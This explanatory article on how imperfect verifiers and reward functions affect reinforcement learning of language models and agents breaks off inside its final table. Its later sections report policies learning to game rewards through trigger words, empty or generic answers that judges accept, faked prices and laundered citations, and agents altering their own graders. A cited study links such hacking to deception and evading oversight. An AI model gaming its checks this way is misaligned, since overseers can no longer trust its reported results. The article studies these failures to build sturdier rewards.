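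State checks reject correct work too, often because the verifier enforces a rule that the agent was never given. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In 57% of these repaired tasks, the verifier did not match the instructions. One verifier required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention.

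An incorrect answer key can make the check reject correct work as well as accept wrong work. In some of the τ-bench tasks that Princeton HAL excludes, the answer key cancels a flight against the airline's policy, so an agent that breaks the policy passes and one that follows it fails. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded in all five attempts at the same airline task. On average, they did so for 20.8% of the original tasks and 40.0% of a corrected subset, so the flawed tasks had made the agents look much less reliable.

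A verifier can calculate whether the final state is acceptable instead of comparing it with a single stored state. In the ERP-Bench purchasing and manufacturing tasks, Rana and Ivanov use an optimisation program to find the lowest possible cost. Their verifier accepts any final state that meets the constraints at that cost, so the agent can choose either of two equally good suppliers. This method works only when a program can express what the task requires. If the specification contains a wrong business rule, the instructions and the verifier will both include it.

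### Matching an answer against a key

For questions with a short answer, a rule-based checker extracts the answer from the model's response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. In mathematics, such checkers seldom accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of accepted answers are correct. The checkers' recall, the share of correct answers that they accept, averages between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checkers may reject more than half of the correct answers.

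The two errors differ so much because a correct answer can take many forms, while a wrong answer rarely matches the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1/3 written as 12/36, which a checker that doesn't simplify fractions will reject. A checker can also reject a correct answer because the model put it in a sentence instead of the expected box, added a unit or wrote in another language. Science answers often contain units or words, which probably explains part of the lower recall.

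Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were in fact correct, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The share of all correct answers that the checker rejected could be much lower. If a policy gets most questions right, a large share of the rejections can be mistaken even when the checker has good recall.

Small changes to a checker's settings can greatly change which answers it accepts. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answer forms that it was supposed to handle. Designers can make a checker more tolerant, but it may then accept wrong answers. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers wrong by one whenever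 the key was 10,000 or more, which is how a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would behave. If an agent were supposed to order 10,000 parts, this checker would accept an order for 10,001.

A substring check passes any response that contains the expected text. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can satisfy such a check by listing every possible answer, and that the check may pass a response that has "not" before the right phrase. So not every program that compares text has the high precision of mathematics checkers.

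### Asking a model to judge

A language model used as a checker can recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3 without a rule for fractions, but it also accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from several studies. The first two rows of this table come from Cai and colleagues, and both use the MATH-500 mathematics problems. The third row comes from a different study that used artificially corrupted wrong answers, so its rates aren't directly comparable.

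| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0 | 10.4 |
| Language model | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0 | 39.2 |

In the MATH-500 comparison, the language model was worse at both rejecting wrong answers and accepting correct ones. The reward model rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected far more correct ones, so using a neural network does not by itself make a verifier lenient.

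A judge can also accept text unrelated to the question. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers replaced the answer with isolated symbols or generic opening phrases. On average, o1 accepted 6.0% of these and GPT-4o 14.6%, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. All four are older models, and newer ones may accept such text less often. But larger models were not reliably better at rejecting it, so a developer would need to test the specific model it uses as a judge.

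Judging also gets harder as the model being judged improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, whose mistakes tend to look more like correct work. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge's error rate measured at the start of training may therefore underestimate its error rate at the end.

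A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran an evaluation 23 times with the same agent and settings on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark scored by a model judge, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark with a model judge, Zhang and colleagues found that the verdict changed on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks. On 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. Averaging several verdicts would reduce the random variation but would not correct a consistent bias.

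In Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, programs first check facts such as whether a file or database record exists. The judge then assesses only qualities that a program can't easily test, such as how clearly the agent communicated, and it cannot overrule a failed check. The combined verdicts matched expert judgements in 95.5% of cases, though that figure comes from the benchmark's designers. Rubric rewards, in which a judge scores a response against written criteria, depend on both the judge and the criteria.

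### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An outcome check can judge an answer correctly and still reward behaviour the designer did not want. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Two arithmetic errors can also cancel out and leave the right answer. A check that covers only the final answer gives both cases the same reward as sound reasoning.

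Gupta and Joshi describe a more systematic case from an inductive logic benchmark. The model receives labelled examples and has to find a general rule that explains them, but the checker tests only whether the output gives the right labels. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Its lists passed the check but can't be used to label new examples.

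Outcome checks on agents often miss whether the agent followed a required procedure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a refund that the agent must confirm with the customer before issuing and report afterwards. If the agent refunds the right amount without asking, the final database is the same as if it had asked. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore examines whether agents in τ-bench conversations reached the right end state, what they did along the way and, separately, what they told customers about company policy. Such checks require a record of the whole rollout and a clear statement of which steps matter. Without that statement, the verifier may penalise a harmless change in the order of steps, as rewards based on a stored sequence of calls do.

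### What decides the direction of the error?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects work depends on what it tests and who wrote it, not on whether it is a program or a model. A checker tends to accept wrong work if it tests only a few features and the work has them, and to reject correct work if it requires one form of answer and the work uses another. Both errors occur in SWE-bench Verified. Its tests cover a limited number of inputs, so some wrong patches pass, and their expected results come from one developer's fix, so some valid alternatives fail.

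An audit's findings also depend on which cases it examines. Rajan looked for wrong patches among those that passed, while OpenAI examined tasks on which models were inconsistent and found many whose checks reject correct solutions. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 agent runs on four tool-use benchmarks without restricting the search to one kind of error. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%), including both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

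It matters who wrote a verifier because people and models usually write them under different conditions. Benchmark developers often have a reference solution and can check that it passes. This exposes tests that are too strict for the reference, but not tests that are too lenient. Zhang and colleagues audited official verifiers from six benchmarks and found errors in both directions, with leniency more common. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of its changes removed.

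Verifiers written by models tend instead to reject correct work. This was the main error among the verifiers that ran when Zhang and colleagues had models write them without access to a reference solution. Most of the tests in Rajan's repair experiment likewise failed on the correct patch. A model that writes a test has to predict how correct code will behave, and one wrong prediction makes the test reject every correct solution. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this mistake, but finding tests that are too lenient requires examples of wrong work as well.

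## What does a model learn from a reward that accepts wrong work?

Verifier errors can slow training, make it plateau, or leave the model worse than it was at the start. The number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them, so *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones.

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the work is correct. For example, a faulty connection might make the purchasing verifier accept one in five wrong orders, regardless of what is wrong with them. The agent cannot raise this false-positive rate. Errors are systematic if they depend on some other feature of the task or the output. If the verifier accepts any order with the wrong quantity, the agent can get more wrong orders accepted by changing the quantity, and the false-positive rate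 can climb towards 100% as the policy changes.

### Random errors weaken the signal

With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct rollout earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate. A wrong rollout's average reward is the false-positive rate. The difference between the two averages is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong rollouts and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct rollouts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference can guide training, and random errors at these rates reduce it by 30%.

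GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 and a large group, the formula gives these gaps:

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with random errors | Share of the gap that remains |
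|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

A verifier that accepts some wrong work does more harm on a hard task than on one the policy solves half the time. When few rollouts are correct, wrong acceptances greatly widen the spread of rewards, which GRPO divides by when it computes advantages.

Rad and colleagues used this gap to model how the probability p of a wrong answer changes during training:

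dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, training doesn't push p in either direction. A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and only 50% of correct ones has a J of −0.1, so training on it would make the policy worse.

The model predicts that random errors can make training take much longer but do not change where it ends, as long as J is positive. If the verifier never rejects correct work, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors to a hundredth. If it randomly rejects any correct work, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same extra training cuts the remaining errors only to a tenth.

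Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with different amounts of noise in the reward, and accuracy began to fall where J crossed zero, as predicted. Within their training budget, however, the type of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

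### How much random noise is tolerable?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of rollouts, and they made this random choice again each time a problem came up. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other such problems without inverting any results.

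Without noise, the average reward late in training was 0.890. Noise rates up to 20% lowered it by less than one percentage point, a rate of 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, and a rate of 30% by 2.0. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. Plesner and colleagues do not claim that 20% is a safe threshold. Their 95% interval for the change in reward at that rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

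The algebra explains some of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves the sizes alone. If A is the advantage without noise and p is now the noise rate, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At a noise rate of 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its noise-free strength. Inverting the rewards of individual rollouts is worse than inverting whole groups, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. At a noise rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.863 with individually inverted rollouts and 0.883 with inverted groups, though the first figure comes from only two runs.

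Another part of the tolerance may come from a format check. The reward also deducted 0.25 for an answer without a properly marked block of code, and the noise did not affect that deduction. Even at a noise rate of 50%, where the test results carry no information on average, the policy could still learn to produce the block. Plesner and colleagues could not fully separate better formatting from better programming. With any composite reward, an intact format check could keep a model improving even though the outcome check has stopped working.

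Other experiments show less tolerance for noise. Gupta and Joshi compare two models trained with inverted rewards on a fixed share of the questions. With 40% of the questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

Wrong answer keys do more lasting damage, because the verifier rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) questions earlier claims of robustness to noise because correct answers had slipped into the supposedly noisy data. It used a model's own supposedly wrong answers as keys and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that truly wrong keys of this kind lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data, and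 by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward on the real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge was used in one run, and the judges differed in several ways, but random noise with a positive J would not make the judge's scores rise while the reward on the real tests fell.

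### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built a setting in which they could introduce systematic errors into the reward and still know the true reward. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could check every answer exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four attempts at each.

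They then altered the verifier one way at a time. Some versions made random errors. Others rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical notation, accepted answers close to the right one, or accepted anything that contained a chosen word. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly in a single attempt. The range in the first row reflects how much randomness the sampling allowed.

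| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6–53.3 | 16.2–28.3 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
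| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, in which the true reward rises more slowly but ends near its normal level. The table shows one exception, OLMo3-7B, whose true reward was still well below that level after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

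Even an extreme false-negative rate did not prevent learning. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to add text that misled the language detector, and both then got better at arithmetic. But false negatives can also make a model worse. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues with errors that depended on format, a small mathematics model's average score on six tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

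A plateau occurs when the true reward rises and then stops at a lower level. By about step 50, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer. All four attempts at a question then usually earned the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. The "Certainly" verifier also led to a plateau, because the model started mostly sound calculations with the word and earned full reward whether or not the result was right.

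In a collapse, the true reward falls. The model trained with the "python" verifier began writing code for the calculation, rather than just inserting the word into its usual working. The code was never run, and the model then stated an arbitrary number as the result. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, although the verifier gave the reward for a single word.

### Why the error rate does not predict the damage

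Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger to explain the difference between a plateau and a collapse. They calculate each rollout's advantage from the true reward, then average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger. In a group with one correct rollout and three wrong ones, the correct rollout has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones.

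They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, training a new OLMo model for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of untrained outputs containing it | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

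A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because training reinforced behaviour that did badly at the task. In the first row, the model ended up repeating its instructions. Triggers with a positive advantage led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct answers. A rare trigger with a negative advantage did no visible harm.

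In the last case, the outcome may depend on whether the policy becomes accurate before it discovers the trigger. A trigger that guarantees a reward of 1 raises the expected reward by 0.8 when the policy is right 20% of the time, but by only 0.1 when it is right 90% of the time. A phrase found in 5.9% of outputs appears in about 22% of groups of four, so early updates mostly compare ordinary right and wrong answers, and the policy may become accurate first. A phrase found in 12.8% of outputs appears in 42% of groups, which gives the policy more early chances to discover the trigger.

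This also explains why unreliable triggers are safer. When the "python" verifier accepted wrong answers only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. Once the policy is right more than half the time, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time.

The damage depends on both the trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which Egashira and colleagues treat as two separate factors. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as damage that follows the product of the two, but the four phrases do not fit a literal product. The product for "let me verify" is half that for "reason step by", yet one model ended at 89% and the other at 2%.

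A verifier's overall error rate doesn't determine whether training succeeds. Untrained OLMo answers about 16% of the questions correctly, so a verifier that accepts any output containing "reason step by" has an initial false-positive rate of at most 15%. Its J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) is at least 0.85, yet training with it collapsed. Training with a verifier that accepted a random half of the wrong answers, for a J of 0.5, produced a model that answered 87.4% of questions correctly.

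In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

The starting model also matters. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other models did not affect it. But it could already produce nearly correct answers, and it collapsed when trained on most versions of the near-miss verifier, whereas the other two models only plateaued.

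Egashira and colleagues then used the perfect verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it for one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, but it also did correct work. The results held for a 32-billion-parameter model and for other training algorithms. However, they all come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, and a real verifier may have several interacting faults.

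### Well-formed wrong work is common from the start

In a composite reward, a valid format or a valid tool call acts as the trigger, and is usually far more common than the phrases above. Before training, the larger of the two tool-calling models in Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments used the right format 58% of the time and was right 32% of the time. At least a quarter of its outputs were therefore well formed but wrong, so a model like this doesn't have to discover the shortcut during training.

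Well-formed rollouts often have a positive average true advantage, because correct work has to be well formed. Suppose 20% of rollouts are correct, 40% are well formed but wrong, and 40% are malformed. The true advantages are +2.0 for correct rollouts and −0.5 for all the others, so the average over all well-formed rollouts, including the correct ones, is +0.33. The arithmetic experiments suggest that if the verifier gave full reward for form alone, training would plateau with many answers still wrong.

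Narrower shortcuts can be worse. Ordering 4 units instead of 40 is always wrong, so its conditional advantage in this example is −0.5. If the untrained policy often makes that mistake and the verifier doesn't check quantities, the same pattern predicts collapse.

With partial credit, correct work still scores higher than well-formed failures, so the risk should be greatest on tasks where no rollout is correct. Egashira and colleagues tested only rewards of 0 and 1, so nobody has yet confirmed that their two factors predict what happens with partial credit.

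### When tasks share the same mistake

Every task updates the same network, so an update that makes a wrong answer less likely on one prompt can do the same on others. The discussion so far has left out this effect. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied it in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication questions, with factors from 2 to 9. For each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, without changing the verifier's false-positive rate.

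A simplified version of their analysis shows why sharing should matter. Let V be the average reward, assumed equal on all prompts, and let u be the share of prompts that accept a particular wrong answer. Without the division by the standard deviation, that answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the model gives the answer equally often on every prompt and the updates carry over equally, the average push is

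u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training makes a wrong answer more common if its reward, u, is greater than the policy's average reward, V, and less common if u is smaller. V rises as the policy improves, so training can first encourage a mistake and later suppress it. If u is 0.7, the advantage, u − V, is +0.2 when V is 0.5 and −0.2 when V is 0.9.

Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the model's probability of giving an accepted answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, this share fell to 2.5% and the model's true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, with the ten runs ending anywhere between 2% and 56%, and accuracy was 84.0%. The contrast was much clearer with sampled GRPO in groups of eight, where the share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one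 question and rose by 66 when all questions accepted the same one.

To check that sharing one network across questions was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy. The number of questions that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of flaw. One removed a wrong answer accepted on every question, and the other removed the same number of unrelated errors. Removing the shared error gave an accuracy 8 points higher than removing the unrelated errors at one learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one. Counting errors would not have revealed this difference, and neither would the verifier's own score, which stayed above 97% in every case.

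A composite reward is likely to contain many errors that are shared across tasks. A schema check gives the same credit on every task that uses the tool, and a verifier that doesn't check quantities misses wrong quantities in every purchase, whereas a mistake in one answer key affects one task. Li and colleagues' result suggests repairing the shared errors first, especially those that match mistakes the model already makes. However, the shared errors in their study were identical two-digit answers, and they have not tested whether a shared type of error has the same effect in a large language model.

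### Shortcuts outside controlled experiments

Policies also learn to exploit flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the model judge tended to approve generic opening phrases, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs ended up as one such phrase. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

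Agents can sometimes alter the program that grades them, which makes it harder to predict how their behavior will change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that in such settings, early attempts at hacking can fail and become less common, then return and succeed. This rebound happens most readily when legitimate work rarely earns a reward.

A policy can also learn a shortcut from its training examples. In one study, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Among eight models that skipped the worked examples, two learned to hack on their own, and their true reward plateaued.

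More seriously, the model may learn something broader than one shortcut. Li and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that hacking learned in production training can generalise into wider misalignment. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues list deception and the gaming of oversight among the behaviours that can follow, and say that these can survive later safety training. They propose that a policy rewarded for many shortcuts may learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. Experiments that measure only arithmetic cannot test this hypothesis about the cause.

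### Does a rising test score show that the reward works?

A developer who worries about all this might check the trained model on a separate benchmark. If its score goes up, the reward would seem to have measured something real. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this does not follow. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the change on MATH-500:

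| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers matching an incorrect label | +24.1 |
| Random | +21.4 |
| Correct format only | +13.8 |

A random reward is equally likely to accept correct and wrong answers, so its J is zero and it contains no information about correctness. Training with it still produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did.

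Researchers disagree about the reason. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. On this account, clipping favours habits this model acquired before reinforcement learning, including reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse, and on a new benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also notes that the prompt format used in training lowered the Qwen model's starting score, so some of the apparent gain may come from the model adjusting to an unfamiliar format.

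*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, argues that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning, and proposes that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. It trains an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differ sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem comes before the string. The rewards are equally uninformative in both cases, so the difference must come from abilities that the instruction brings out.

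As a precaution compatible with these explanations, Gupta and Joshi recommend training the same model with a random reward and with a format reward, and testing all the versions on problems published after the model's training data was collected. If a composite reward improves the model no more than the format reward does, the developer has no evidence that the composite reward's other checks taught the model anything.

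## How can a reward function be tested before training?

Comparing a reward with a random one, or with one for format alone, takes several training runs. Developers can find many faults sooner by giving the verifier outputs that they already know to be right or wrong and looking at the scores. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run an agent that does nothing. It should score zero.
2. Run a known correct solution. It should get full marks.
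3. Change the correct solution in one respect at a time. It should lose reward if the change matters and keep it if not.
4. Run a lenient verifier and a strict one on the same outputs, and read the cases on which they disagree.
5. Search for wrong outputs that score highly.

Suppose the reward for the purchasing task gives 0.1 for format, 0.1 for schema, 0.2 for meeting the constraints, 0.1 for execution and 0.5 for the outcome. The outcome check passes if the ordering system holds a new order for 40 units of P-117. The budget check multiplies quantity by unit price for each of the agent's orders and adds up the results. The first three steps then give these scores:

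| Output | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| No orders | 0 | 0.5 |
| The correct order | 1 | 1 |
| Quantity of 4 | Below 1 | 0.5 |
| Part P-171 | Below 1 | 0.5 |
| The correct order, plus 10 units of P-171 at $50 each | Below 1 | 1 |
| An approved supplier that charges $200, with `unit_price` entered as 100 | Below 1 | 1 |
| The correct order with its arguments in another sequence | 1 | 1 |
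| Another approved supplier with the same price and delivery date | 1 | 1 |

The reward fails three of the eight tests. An empty list of orders passes every check except the outcome check. The verifier doesn't check for unrequested orders. Because the agent fills in `unit_price`, it can meet any budget by entering a low price. The developer could fix these faults by withholding all credit until the agent places an order, comparing the whole ordering system before and after the rollout, and taking prices from the suppliers' lists.

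A reward function can also pass a test for the wrong reason. A duplicate of the correct order would lose the constraint points, but only because the two orders together cost $8,000. If the part cost $60, they would cost $4,800 and the duplicate would get full marks.

### Doing nothing and replaying a solution

Rana and Ivanov ran the first two tests on all 300 tasks in ERP-Bench. An agent that did nothing scored zero on every task, and the known solution always got full marks.

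Two groups of tasks needed a special rule to get the first result. In one group, the agent repairs a plan after a supplier cancels or a production line stops. It earns more for staying close to the original plan, and an agent that does nothing stays as close as possible. In the other group, the agent has to accept some customers' orders and reject others, and an agent that does nothing has accepted none of the orders it should reject. The verifier therefore gives zero if the broken plan is still in place or if the agent has changed none of the relevant records.

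The do-nothing test needs more care when the correct outcome is no change, as with the impossible requests in τ-bench, because an agent that does nothing leaves the correct final state. If no approved supplier can deliver by Friday, the purchasing agent should place no order and explain why, so the verifier also has to check the agent's message for that explanation.

These two tests cover only the extremes. A verifier that gave full marks to any order at all would pass both.

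### Changing one thing in a correct solution

The third test adapts mutation testing, in which software engineers put small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applies it to two benchmarks: AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, where they fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business software system. Researchers have also used these benchmarks' verifiers as training rewards.

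Some of Abrich's edits left out or altered requested work, and others added an unrequested change. A separate check examined the saved data before the verifier graded each run. This check was needed because an app may ignore a repeated request, and the verifier should then accept the edited run as correct.

| Edit | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Accepted and confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
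| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The other nine WorkArena runs with missing work were harmless because the field the agent skipped already held the right value. In the other 33 AppWorld runs, the repeated request didn't increase the number of database changes, so Abrich did not count these runs as errors.

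In one AppWorld task, the agent requests money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, and the edited run sends the last one twice. The verifier matches requests to expected payments by recipient, so the duplicate and the original match the same expected payment. Abrich added a rule that each person who owes money should get exactly one request, and a similar rule for another type of task. The new rules rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

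WorkArena's verifier had a different fault. A script in the web page records any change to a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the record. Running the verifier after every field entry caught some of the extra changes, but the verifier still gave full reward when the agent filled in an unrequested text field just before submitting.

A run that sends a duplicate payment request gets the same reward as the correct run, so training neither encourages nor discourages the duplicate. If a policy sends duplicates for some other reason, such as retrying when a reply is slow, training with this reward would not correct it.

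Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between missing work and extra changes partly reflects where he looked. The counts also don't measure how often agents make such changes.

A developer can also test a verifier without making any edits, by giving it the correct solution to a different task. When Abrich did this, some of the tasks differed in only one parameter, and the verifiers rejected all 118 of those close matches. For the purchasing task, a developer could submit a correct order for P-171 to the verifier for P-117.

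### Altered solutions and real attempts

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier for agents that work on a simulated phone. The verifier compares the agent's state-changing actions with a stored list of required ones, but doesn't restrict how the agent looks things up. It requires an exact match for values such as email identifiers, and uses a language model to judge whether two messages are equivalent. It also checks that the agent performed dependent actions in the right order and, where the task sets a time, acted within a tolerance window.

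Froger and colleagues altered the stored solutions in ways that they knew should or should not matter, and checked that the verdicts changed accordingly. They warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered solutions may not resemble what an agent would do. They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand:

| Verifier | Agreement with the labels | Precision | Recall |
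|---|---|---|---|
| Language model given all the criteria | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Full verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The precision and recall figures imply that the language model alone accepted about a third of the wrong attempts, while the full verifier accepted fewer than 1% of them. Real attempts usefully supplement altered solutions because nobody has to think of the mistakes in advance. But they show only the mistakes that agents make now, and agents may make different ones as training changes the policy.

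### Testing partial credit

Because partial credit can reinforce wrong work that falls short of full marks, the developer also needs to know whether making a rollout worse can raise its score or leave it unchanged. For each edit, the quantity to measure is the margin

M = R(edited rollout) − R(original rollout)

which should be negative if the edit makes the work worse. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, measured it for agents that search a collection of documents, answer a question and cite their sources. They counted an edit as successful if M was zero or more.

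Their base reward adds points for answer quality, supporting evidence and correct form. It subtracts points for searches, invalid actions, length and a set of seven warning signs. They made three edits to existing rollouts, each of which left the answer unchanged:

- delete every search but keep the citations;
- replace a citation with the identifier of a document that does not exist;
- replace a citation with a real document that the agent never retrieved.

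A purchasing agent could do something similar by citing a supplier's quotation that exists but that it never looked up.

All three edits always succeeded against a reward that depended only on the answer. When that reward also penalised each search, deleting the searches raised the score. The base reward penalised the first two edits in every case, but the third, which Liu, Cui and colleagues call citation laundering, sometimes succeeded. They generated up to eight replacement citations for each rollout and tested both the top-ranked one and the one that scored highest.

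| Reward | Success of the top-ranked replacement (%) | Success of the highest-scoring replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
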